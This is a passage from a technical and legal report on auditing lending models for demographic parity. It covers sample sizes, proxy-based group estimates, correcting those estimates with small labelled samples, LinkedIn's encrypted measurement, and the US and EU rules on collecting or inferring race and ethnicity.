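where M is the number of models on the list, ε is the permitted error in the gap and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With 1,000 candidate models, an error of 5 points and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 86,000 people. A million candidates would raise it only to about 136,000. By comparison, measuring the gap of one fixed model to the same precision takes about 1,500 people, half from each group.

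An infinite list of models, such as all linear rules, needs a different measure of size. Ajarra and Basu introduce the SP dimension, which is based on how many patterns of acceptance across the two groups the models can produce, with patterns that discriminate in the same way counted once. For linear rules with two inputs, three people can receive eight combinations of decisions, but only five count as distinct, so the SP dimension is the base-2 logarithm of five, or about 2.3. A weak audit then needs at least on the order of 2.3/ε² people, or about 900 for an error ε of 5 percentage points. The number proven sufficient is about 2.5 million with equal groups, and 2.8 times as large if one group makes up only 10% of the sample. For models that can fit any pattern of decisions on samples of any size, Ajarra and Basu prove that no finite sample is enough.

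In the paper's experiments, a small neural network or a random forest replaced a logistic regression. With 1,000 labelled people, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 points on the COMPAS data and 0.8 points on student records. The paper also describes the error as staying below half a point, which these figures contradict.

The theory covers changes to the model in a fixed population, so it doesn't apply if the applicants change too. It also requires a group label for every person in the sample.

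## Auditing with a small sample of group labels

An auditor who learns the group of even a few current applicants can detect changes that don't show up in unlabelled data. When cell 3 became half group a, the lender's parity gap grew to 10.7 points while the weighted estimate stayed at zero. With a random sample of 1,500 applicants who state their group, the auditor would almost certainly detect that gap, but would miss the 3.5-point gap from the recession about seven times in ten.

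### What 1,500 labels can measure

The simplest audit counts approvals by group in the labelled sample. With n_a and n_b labelled people in the two groups and selection rates r_a and r_b, the 95% margin of error on the parity gap is

1.96 × √[r_a(1 − r_a)/n_a + r_b(1 − r_b)/n_b].

If the lender accepts 65% of each group, 1,500 labels give a margin of about ±4.8 points when the groups are equal in size. When one group makes up 10% of the sample, the margin is ±8 points, and most of the error comes from having only 150 people in that group. Narrowing the margin to ±1 point would take about 35,000 labels even with equal groups.

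Unlabelled records are a poor substitute for a sample of group labels. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues point out that the weighted estimate can converge to a wrong answer however much data the auditor adds. Better census tables would not help much either, since *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) concludes that random variation in BISG's probabilities is generally negligible in practice. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) recommends checking proxy-based results against a small, high-quality random survey, even for an auditor with millions of records.

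### Correcting a weighted estimate

An auditor can also use the labels to correct the weighted estimate. Let D be the decision and p̂ the estimated probability that a person belongs to group a. The share of all applicants who both belong to group a and have a loan is then approximately

average of D · p̂ over all applicants + average of D · (1{A = a} − p̂) over labelled applicants.

The second average measures how far off the probabilities are among accepted people. The auditor corrects group a's share of applicants in the same way, leaving out D, and divides the first corrected estimate by this one to get the group's selection rate.

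Suppose the auditor of the parity-trained lender knows only whether each applicant lives in the north or the south. Based on the area probabilities, 54.6% of borrowers belong to group a, but in the labelled sample only about 50% do. For every 1,000 applicants, the correction moves 30 loans from group a's count to group b's, which removes the false gap of 12 points.

The next table shows how the correction performs with other information, using the same 1,500 labels and many more unlabelled applicants. The surnames come from the earlier example. They identify the group correctly 85% of the time and are unrelated to the other answers on the form. All figures are in percentage points, and the true gap is zero.

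| Source of the group probabilities | Estimate without labels | Margin after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct count of labels) | – | ±4.8 |
| Area | 12 | ±4.5 |
| All answers on the form | 0 | ±4.5 |
| Surname | 0 | ±3.4 |
| Surname and area | 7 | ±3.3 |
| Guess from area, treated as certain | 30 | ±5.5 |

With equal groups, the correction is more precise than a direct count when the probabilities have a lower average squared error than a 50% guess for everyone. This average gives refused applicants more weight because they are the minority. Surnames are the most helpful single source, and an auditor without them would need about 2,900 labels for the same margin. Treating the area guesses as certain makes the correction less precise, because the labels then have to correct large errors.

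A proxy's accuracy is a better guide here than it was without labels, because once the labels remove the bias, accuracy mainly affects the margin of error.

Recalibrating the probabilities is a weaker use of labels. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) adjusted BISG for one national health plan, using members who had reported their race. The adjusted predictions matched the racial make-up of those members exactly. But the lender's probabilities are already right for each area, so recalibrating them would leave the false 12-point gap in place. To correct the gap, the auditor has to measure the errors among accepted people.

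### Two estimates on either side of the gap

Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, use labels to check whether two proxy-based estimates lie on opposite sides of the true gap. One is the weighted estimate. The other, the linear estimate, is the slope from a regression of decisions on p̂. In large samples, if p̂ is correct for each value of the proxy,

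weighted estimate = gap − E[Cov(D, 1{A = a} | p̂)] / Var(A)

linear estimate = gap + E[Cov(D, p̂ | A)] / Var(p̂).

The first formula restates the error that Chen and colleagues derived. In the second, the covariance is positive if, within each group, people with a higher p̂ get more loans. When both covariances are positive, the weighted estimate is a lower bound on the true gap and the linear estimate is an upper bound. When both are negative, the bounds swap. The auditor checks the signs on the labelled sample and then calculates both estimates on all the data.

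Elzayn and colleagues tested this on voter files from six southern US states where voters had reported their race. In each state they trained a model to predict who would vote in 2016, then measured the gap between Black and other voters on 150,000 records, using race labels for only 1,500. With an allowance for sampling error, the true gap always fell within the bounds. The bounds almost always gave the direction of the gap, and were on average 3.8 times narrower than those from the method of Kallus and colleagues, which ran from about −50 to +50 points.

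The measurement test did not compare the bounds with a direct count, and they look less impressive against one. For the random forests in the study, the bounds were within 5 points of the true gap. If a quarter of voters are Black and the selection rate is 65%, a direct count using 1,500 labels would have a margin of error of about ±5.6 points.

### Why the bounds fail at parity

The weighted estimate equals the linear estimate multiplied by Var(p̂)/Var(A), a ratio that cannot be negative. The two estimates therefore have the same sign, and the interval between them cannot include zero unless both are zero. Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that two positive covariances imply that the true gap is positive.

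For the parity-trained lender with area as the proxy, acceptance rises from 50% in the south, where p̂ is 0.3, to 80% in the north, where p̂ is 0.7. The linear estimate is the rise in acceptance divided by the rise in p̂, 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. The weighted estimate is 0.12. Both are above the true gap of zero.

The covariances have opposite signs. Among people in the same area, group b gets more loans, which gives a covariance of −0.03. Within each group, northerners get more loans, which gives +0.03. At exact parity these two patterns always offset each other, so the signs differ for any model whose selection rate rises or falls with the proxy.

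A check on 1,500 labels would easily detect the negative covariance here. The auditor would then know that the true gap is below 0.12, but would have no lower bound. A direct count or a corrected estimate would be more useful.

### Training with few labels

The same two estimates can guide training. Elzayn and colleagues require the linear estimate, computed on all the training data, to stay within a chosen limit, and both covariances to have the same sign on the part with group labels. They train one model with positive covariances and one with negative covariances, then keep the more accurate of those that meet the conditions.

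They compared this with Mozannar and colleagues' variant of the reduction, which runs Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient but computes prediction error on every record and the fairness penalty only on records with group labels. The experiment used 150,000 Florida voters, 1,500 of them with group labels, and set four limits on each of three fairness measures. Averaged over ten trials, the new method met all 12 limits on the test data, and the variant met none.

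Sampling error can explain much of that failure. About 14% of Florida voters in the file were Black, so 1,500 labels would include about 210 Black voters. With a 65% selection rate, the margin of error on the parity gap would be ±7 points, while the limits ranged from 4 to 10 points. A model could therefore satisfy the limit on the labelled records and break it on new ones. The researchers also had no estimate of one term in the variant's guarantee and set it to zero, which left the variant with little protection.

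Individual runs of the new method were less reliable than the averages. The covariance conditions held on the labelled data in about 81% of cases, and the linear estimate met its limit in 75%. The estimates bounded the true gap on test data in about 97% of cases. These figures come from an appendix that corrects the main text, which reported complete success. Accuracy was usually within 2 points of that of a model trained with race labels for everyone, but not at the two strictest limits on the parity gap.

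This training method is also a poor choice for a developer who wants exact parity. A limit of zero would force both estimates to zero, so the lender would have to equalise acceptance between north and south as well as between the groups. In the lending example, the best rule that does both has an error of 48.5%, no better than refusing everyone, while the ordinary reduction with real labels reaches parity with an error of 33.5%. The problem is smaller if the developer allows a larger gap or has a proxy that is less closely related to repayment.

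### Who answers a survey

The margins above assume a random sample in which everyone answers. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, report that LinkedIn's voluntary survey provides race or ethnicity labels for only about 6% of its US members. At that rate, the lender would have to ask 25,000 applicants to get 1,500 answers.

A low response rate means the auditor must ask more people, but a response rate that depends on the decision can bias the estimate. Suppose a lender approves 65% of applicants in both groups, and refused members of group b answer half as often as everyone else. The selection rate among group b's respondents is then 65/(65 + 17.5), or 79%, so the lender appears to favour group b by 14 points. Asking more people would not reduce this error. If members of group b answered less often regardless of the decision,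 the direct count would be less precise but still correct on average.

The lender can reduce the risk by asking applicants before it decides, if the law allows it, and giving the answers to a third party not involved in lending. Applicants who expect a refusal may still be less willing to answer. LinkedIn tried to correct for non-response by estimating each member's probability of taking part in its survey. Osoba and colleagues found that the corrected results were right in direction but unreliable in size, and each AI system would have needed its own correction.

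Auditors can also match applicants to public records that include race, as Elzayn and colleagues suggest. This avoids asking applicants for their race, but people who appear in the records may differ from those who do not, so the auditor still has to check who is missing.

### LinkedIn's encrypted measurement

LinkedIn combines its survey answers with BISG to measure fairness without creating a lasting file of members' races. The calculation is run by two teams, the responsible AI team, which has the group probabilities, and the product team, which has the scores and outcomes from the system being tested.

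1. The responsible AI team calculates six group probabilities for each member, combines them with randomly altered survey answers, and adjusts the most confident probabilities so that survey respondents do not stand out.
2. Both teams encrypt their member identifiers in a way that lets them match records without reading each other's lists. The responsible AI team deletes its unencrypted table.
3. The product team encrypts its test values with homomorphic encryption, which allows someone without the key to add encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones.
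4. The responsible AI team weights the encrypted values by the group probabilities, adds them up and returns the encrypted totals.
5. The product team decrypts the totals and divides them to get an average for each group.

The product team sees its own data and the group averages, but never anyone's probabilities. The responsible AI team never sees the test values, and during the calculation it cannot tell whose probabilities it is using.

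LinkedIn's two published production tests measure ranking quality, not selection rates. One tested for cases where a lower-ranked member from one group proved more relevant than a higher-ranked neighbour from another. The other compared the quality of recommendations shown to each group of viewers. The protocol could also calculate a weighted parity gap if the product team supplied decisions as zeros and ones. Osoba and colleagues used the same kind of weighted average to estimate each racial group's share of senior jobs.

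Neither production test found a statistically significant disparity, but this is limited evidence of equal treatment. LinkedIn reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap. For two groups measured equally precisely, this requires a difference about 40% larger than an ordinary significance test does. The intervals also don't account for errors in BISG, which LinkedIn has not calibrated to its members. Members whose group BISG cannot predict make real differences look smaller.

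Encryption hardly reduces accuracy. On artificial data with known answers, the encrypted calculation was correct to within 0.0003. Engineering was the bigger difficulty, since testing took at least ten times as much effort as for comparable software run by a single party.

The random changes to survey answers reduce the audit's accuracy more. LinkedIn's randomised response replaces 5.26% of the answers with another category. If the lender had two equal groups and changed labels at that rate, a direct count would show its 40-point gap as 36 points. An auditor who knows the rate can undo this bias, as Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) note in *P2NIA*. For the parity-trained lender, doing so would widen the margin from ±4.8 to ±5.4 points.

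The changes distort the records of small groups much more. With six categories, about 1% of the people in each category are moved into each of the others. If a group makes up 1% of respondents, slightly more than half the people recorded in it after the changes belong to other groups. A selection rate calculated from those records would be almost meaningless without a correction, and the corrected rate would have a wide margin of error.

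### Measurement at Meta and Airbnb

Under its 2022 settlement, Meta agreed with the Justice Department on targets for its system to reduce bias in advert delivery, with court oversight due to run until 27 June 2026. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the government accepted, reviews Meta's compliance reports. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond whether Meta met the targets and examines how both the settlement's terms and the system affect discrimination in practice.

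Airbnb's Project Lighthouse, announced in 2020, measures differences in how often guests' bookings succeed. According to Osoba and colleagues, it uses demographic estimates from a third party, and an outside organisation helps with the calculation. The project protects guests by making each record indistinguishable from several others. Meta instead adds random noise to group totals, while LinkedIn changes individual survey answers before any calculation begins.

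### What an audit should disclose

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, explains that audits published under New York City's law on automated hiring tools must state how many people have an unknown demographic category and where the data came from. They must also compare selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. The city's rules let auditors exclude categories that make up less than 2% of the data.

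Even a small share of missing group labels can matter. Suppose the lender has labels for 90% of its applicants, with equal groups and a 65% selection rate in each, and the other 10% also have a 65% selection rate. Dropping the unlabelled applicants would give an estimated gap of zero, but the true gap could be as large as 9 points in either direction, depending on which of them belong to which group.

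Tomar proposes nine items for audit reports, including whether labels are missing more often for some groups, which combined group fares worst, and how much the results change when the auditor reruns the audit with complete labels and a different random seed. In tests on US census data, hiding labels changed the recommended fairness method in 37% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit changed it in 54%, partly because the reruns also used different samples of people. The experiments hid labels only from the training methods and kept them for measuring the results, so they do not show how missing labels affect a measured parity gap.

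For a parity audit, the preceding calculations suggest a few more specific disclosures:

- the number of labelled people accepted and refused in each group, and how the auditor chose them
- the response rate among accepted and refused applicants
- the date of the labels and the population they describe
- the average error of the group probabilities among all labelled people and among accepted ones, with margins
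- the rate at which anyone altered the labels for privacy, and whether the estimate corrects for this.

Readers could then see whether a small reported gap was measured precisely or rests on weak data. A gap of 1 point with a margin of ±8 points does not show that a lender has reached parity.

### Who should supply the labels

A small sample of labels is also easy to manipulate. Suppose the lender accepts 80% of group a and 70% of group b, and gives the auditor 1,500 labelled records, half from each group. If it leaves out 94 refused applicants from group b, about 6% of the sample, group b's selection rate rises to 80% and matches group a's, even if every remaining record is genuine. An auditor can prevent this by drawing the sample from the full list of applications and having an independent body collect the labels.

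A firm that supplies the attribute model can cheat in a similar way, since a model that ignores the inputs makes any lender appear to satisfy parity. An honest firm can get the same false result by training and auditing with the same proxy, as in the earlier example. Group labels from another source would expose both problems.

Outside auditors still need information from the firm. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained an income model on Californians and audited it with people from other US states. The measured parity gap was off by about 13 points on average, although the true gap was 1 point. They propose that the firm run its model on its own data and release either a randomly altered copy or artificial records with similar statistics. This protects individuals and gives the auditor data from the right population, but the auditor has to trust the firm to prepare the file honestly.

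Encryption does not solve this problem. In LinkedIn's system, both teams belong to the company, and the protocol keeps their data private but does not prove that the data is correct. An outside auditor could replace the responsible AI team and hold the labels, but the product team could still enter false decisions. The auditor would have to compare a random sample of those entries with the decisions that applicants actually received.

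## What the law allows: collecting, using and inferring group membership

A random sample of applicants who state their group would resolve most doubts about a parity audit. But in the US, Regulation B, the main federal regulation against discrimination in credit, bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race or sex, with a few exceptions. European Union law restricts how firms handle data on ethnicity, even when people volunteer it. Both sets of rules also affect whether a lender may train a classifier for parity.

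### Training with group labels in the United States

US law distinguishes intentional discrimination (disparate treatment) from the unequal effect of a neutral policy that has no legitimate justification (disparate impact). Avoiding disparate-impact claims used to be a lender's main legal reason to train for parity.

In credit, the federal government has largely withdrawn that reason. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, and from 1977 it recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), deletes the test and adds that ECOA does not recognise it. The bureau argues from the wording of the Act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics but has no language about effects. The Supreme Court relied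 on such language when it allowed disparate-impact claims in employment and housing, but it has never decided whether they are allowed in credit.

Opponents point out that congressional reports from 1975 and 1976 support an effects test. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* argues that the bureau has discarded 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change.

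The amended regulation has been in force since 21 July 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule, and written arguments will continue until January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community-development association filed a second suit on 29 October.

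Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims outside ECOA. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans, and the Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowing such claims under that Act still stands. Some states also have their own fair-lending laws.

In employment, the statute itself provides for disparate-impact claims, so the government cannot abolish them by changing a regulation. A 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to use disparate-impact liability as little as possible, and in a June 2026 opinion the Justice Department called the hiring guidelines unconstitutional. Neither binds the courts, and workers can still sue.

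### Is parity training disparate treatment?

A developer who trains by reductions uses people's race or sex to weight the training examples, but the finished model doesn't take either as an input. No US court appears to have decided whether using them this way counts as disparate treatment.

Defenders can point out that ECOA protects applicants, and that a group-blind model's decision would stay the same if an applicant's race changed but their answers did not. They can also cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 employment case in which the Supreme Court allowed employers designing a test to consider how to give people of every race a fair opportunity. A developer who sets the weights before anyone applies is arguably doing the same.

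The other side can cite the same case, in which the Court ruled against a city that threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did much better. An employer that takes such a step because of race needs strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Section 1002.6 of Regulation B also forbids lenders from considering race or sex in any system for evaluating creditworthiness, and a lender's training procedure is arguably part of such a system.

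In the lending example, the lender at exact parity refuses half of the applicants in cell 2, most of whom would repay, because three quarters of that cell belong to group a. If the cell were evenly split between the groups and the parity charge stayed the same, the lender would accept everyone in it. A refused applicant could therefore argue that the lender had deliberately used their answers as a proxy for race. Even some supporters of the bureau's rule told the bureau that deliberately using a proxy is disparate treatment.

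The bureau's reasoning also supports the critics. The bureau worried that disparate-impact liability might lead lenders to consider prohibited characteristics "in developing policies and procedures", contrary to ECOA's purposes, and parity training closely fits that description. But the bureau was explaining why it had dropped the effects test, and did not rule on any training method.

The defenders' argument is stronger when a developer picks the model with the smallest gap from several of similar accuracy than when a lender enforces exact parity, which means turning away people it expects to repay and accepting others it expects to default. The 2026 rule makes both practices harder to defend in consumer credit, because a lender can no longer easily say that ECOA required it to reduce the gap.

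Openly using race in the decision is riskier still. ECOA lets lenders set up special-purpose credit programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit, and some used race or sex as a condition of eligibility. The April rule ended that use, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summary. A lender with group labels therefore has little legal room to adopt a separate cut-off for each group, even though doing so would reduce its error at parity.

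### Training with group labels in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. The categories include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. They do not include sex or age, so a European lender can train for parity between men and women under the GDPR's ordinary rules. The lender needs an exception to use data on ethnicity, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

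The AI Act of 2024 supplied such a law, but only for firms that develop high-risk AI systems, a category that includes credit scoring of individuals. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, moved the permission to a new Article 4a. It now also covers developers of other AI systems and the firms that use AI systems, whether high-risk or not. A firm may process special-category data to detect and correct bias if it meets all of these conditions:

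- The processing is strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The firm limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the firm documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
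- The firm deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- The firm's records explain why it needed this data.

The National Law Review reports that the EU's data-protection bodies asked for the strict necessity test to apply to the extended permission. The adopted text includes this test. An independent guide to the amendment, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, notes that the new law delays most duties for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, by 16 months. The permission to process the data already applies, so that developers can prepare.

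Because Article 4a covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, it gives a developer a basis for using ethnicity labels in a reduction. The weights can reveal people's groups even after the developer deletes the label column, so the developer should protect and later delete the weighted file as if it still contained the labels. The condition on other parties is harder to meet. On a strict reading, it prevents a developer from having a separate organisation hold the labels and calculate the weights.

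Article 4a removes only the data-protection obstacle, and the lender still has to comply with equality law. EU directives ban indirect discrimination by ethnicity in services open to the public, which gives a European lender a reason to reduce a parity gap. They also ban direct discrimination, and they let member states decide how far firms may go to compensate for disadvantage. It is as unclear in Europe as in the United States whether a lender may refuse good borrowers to reach exact parity.

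### Collecting labels from live applicants

The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* bans a lender from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a credit transaction. The April 2026 rule did not lift this ban.

Mortgages are the main exception. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*, a lender must ask for ethnicity, race and sex when someone applies for a loan to buy or refinance their main home. Applicants may decline, in which case the lender must record these characteristics as far as possible from the person's appearance or surname. The lender's records can therefore mix applicants' own answers with the lender's guesses, and an auditor who counts approvals by group should separate the two. If someone applies by post, or online without video, and leaves the questions blank, the lender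 need not ask again.

The large federal collection of mortgage data, which Chen and colleagues and Kallus and colleagues used to test proxies, exists because of a similar duty. Some small-business lenders must also collect the ethnicity, race and sex of a firm's main owners, although the bureau narrowed that duty in May 2026. Any lender may collect such information if a court order or a settlement with an enforcement agency requires it.

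A lender that offers personal loans or credit cards has to rely on the exception for a self-test, which is a voluntary check of its own compliance with ECOA. It may ask applicants for their group if it tells them that:

- answering is optional
- the purpose is to monitor compliance with ECOA
- federal law forbids discrimination based on the answer or on a refusal to answer
- the lender will guess from appearance or surname if they decline, where it intends to do so.

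Lenders have an incentive to use this exception because the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* makes self-test results privileged. Neither a government agency nor an applicant can obtain them to prove a violation of ECOA. The privilege covers only data that the lender could not have derived from its existing files, so it applies to a survey of applicants but not to a statistical analysis of loan files. If the test shows that a violation probably occurred, the lender must take corrective action to keep the privilege. The privilege does not apply in cases brought only under state law.

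A lender can share the results with an outside auditor and keep the privilege, but loses it by publishing any part of them. The lender can publish the survey's method, scope and dates because they were never privileged. But the figures outsiders need most, the number of people accepted in each group and the measured gap, are results. So the regulation encourages lenders to measure gaps but also gives them a reason to keep the measurements private.

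The 2026 rule also makes it less clear what counts as a self-test. The lender must design and use the test specifically to check compliance with ECOA. If ECOA forbids only intentional discrimination, an agency could argue that a survey meant only to measure the parity gap does not check compliance with it. The lender could reply that unequal approval rates may be evidence of intent. The lender would be safer designing the survey to investigate disparate treatment as well, for instance by checking whether loan officers override the model more often for one group.

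In the EU, Article 4a allows a lender to collect applicants' ethnicity if the lender meets the conditions above. To show necessity, it can point to the errors of address-based audits and to the shifts it cannot detect from unlabelled data. The lender would find it harder to justify asking every applicant if a sample of 1,500 were enough for a sufficiently precise audit.

### Inferring labels for an audit

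Regulation B bans asking applicants about their race, but an auditor can estimate race from a surname and an address without asking. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used such estimates for enforcement. Lenders are still uneasy about them, and a few commenters on the 2026 rule asked the bureau to say whether lenders may lawfully use these estimates to check their own compliance. The self-test privilege does not cover such an analysis, because it uses existing loan files.

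New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, prohibits the use of "imputed or inferred data" about group membership in these audits. An employer with too few demographic records may use test data or records from other employers that use the same tool.

The ban protects candidates from audits that rely on misleading proxies, but it also rules out the weighted estimate that uses all of the model's inputs, even though that estimate can be exact. The alternative, test data, may be worse, because the department requires only an explanation of where the data came from. An employer could apparently test the model on the same data it used to train it for parity, and the audit would then contain no information about current candidates.

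Colorado's insurance regulator took the opposite approach in a 2023 draft rule for life insurers. The draft required insurers to estimate applicants' race or ethnicity with BIFSG, the version of BISG that adds first names, and to test their decisions for differences between groups. Insurers would all measure disparities the same way, so their results would share the method's errors.

| Rule | Area | Inferred group membership |
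|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, mortgage monitoring | Buying or refinancing a main home | Required, as far as possible, if the applicant declines to answer |
| Regulation B, other consumer credit | Personal loans, cards | No express ban |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion | Forbidden in the required audit |
| Colorado's 2023 draft | Life insurance | Required |
| EU AI Act, Article 4a | AI systems in general | Permitted under strict conditions, where the estimate is special-category data |

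The EU entry depends on whether an estimate of someone's ethnicity "reveals" it. The EU's Court of Justice has read the special categories broadly. In 2022 it held that the name of a person's spouse can be special-category data because it can indirectly disclose sexual orientation. In 2024 it held that orders from an online pharmacy are health data even if it is only probable that the medicine is for the customer. Neither case concerned estimated ethnicity, but the reasoning suggests that a high probability of belonging to an ethnic group, stored next to a person's name, is special-category data. A probability of 45% reveals much less, and the Court has not said how high the probability must be. Inferring ethnicity may therefore not be legally easier for a European firm than asking for it.

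An auditor can sometimes avoid creating such records. The weighted estimate requires only the number of applicants and loans for each set of inputs. In the lending example, the auditor can multiply the 250 loans in cell 3 by group a's one-fifth share without assigning a probability to any named applicant. This works because the form sorts everyone into four large cells. With dozens of detailed inputs, almost every applicant would be alone in a cell.

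### One lender's options

Suppose the lender in the example offers personal loans in the United States. It may run the weighted estimate each month, since this uses only answers applicants have already given, but a regulator or a plaintiff could obtain the results. To check the attribute model against real group labels, the lender can survey a sample of current applicants as a self-test. It should not use the survey answers in routine training, because that would go beyond a compliance check.

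The lender has a harder decision if the survey finds a gap, such as the 10.7 points that opened when cell 3 became half group a. Under the bureau's reading of ECOA, the gap is probably not a violation, so the lender doesn't have to correct it. If it retrains to restore parity anyway, it risks a disparate-treatment claim and can't argue that ECOA required the change. A mortgage lender has a stronger justification for retraining, because the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims. The mortgage lender can also find the gap by counting the group labels it already has to collect.

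The provisions of Regulation B described above do not require the lender to destroy its attribute model, but the lender would be wise to keep the model away from the people and software that make lending decisions. If the lender used the model's estimates to adjust individual decisions, as some post-processing methods do, it would be much harder to deny that race had affected those decisions.

A European lender must delete the ethnicity labels once it has corrected the bias, so it has to fit the attribute model before then. It can probably keep a table of group a's share of each cell, because each share describes at least 200 people and identifies none of them. It is less clear whether the lender can keep a complex model. The EU's data-protection board said in 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that regulators must judge each case by whether someone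 could extract information about individuals from the model. When the table goes out of date, the lender needs new labels and must show again that collecting them is strictly necessary.
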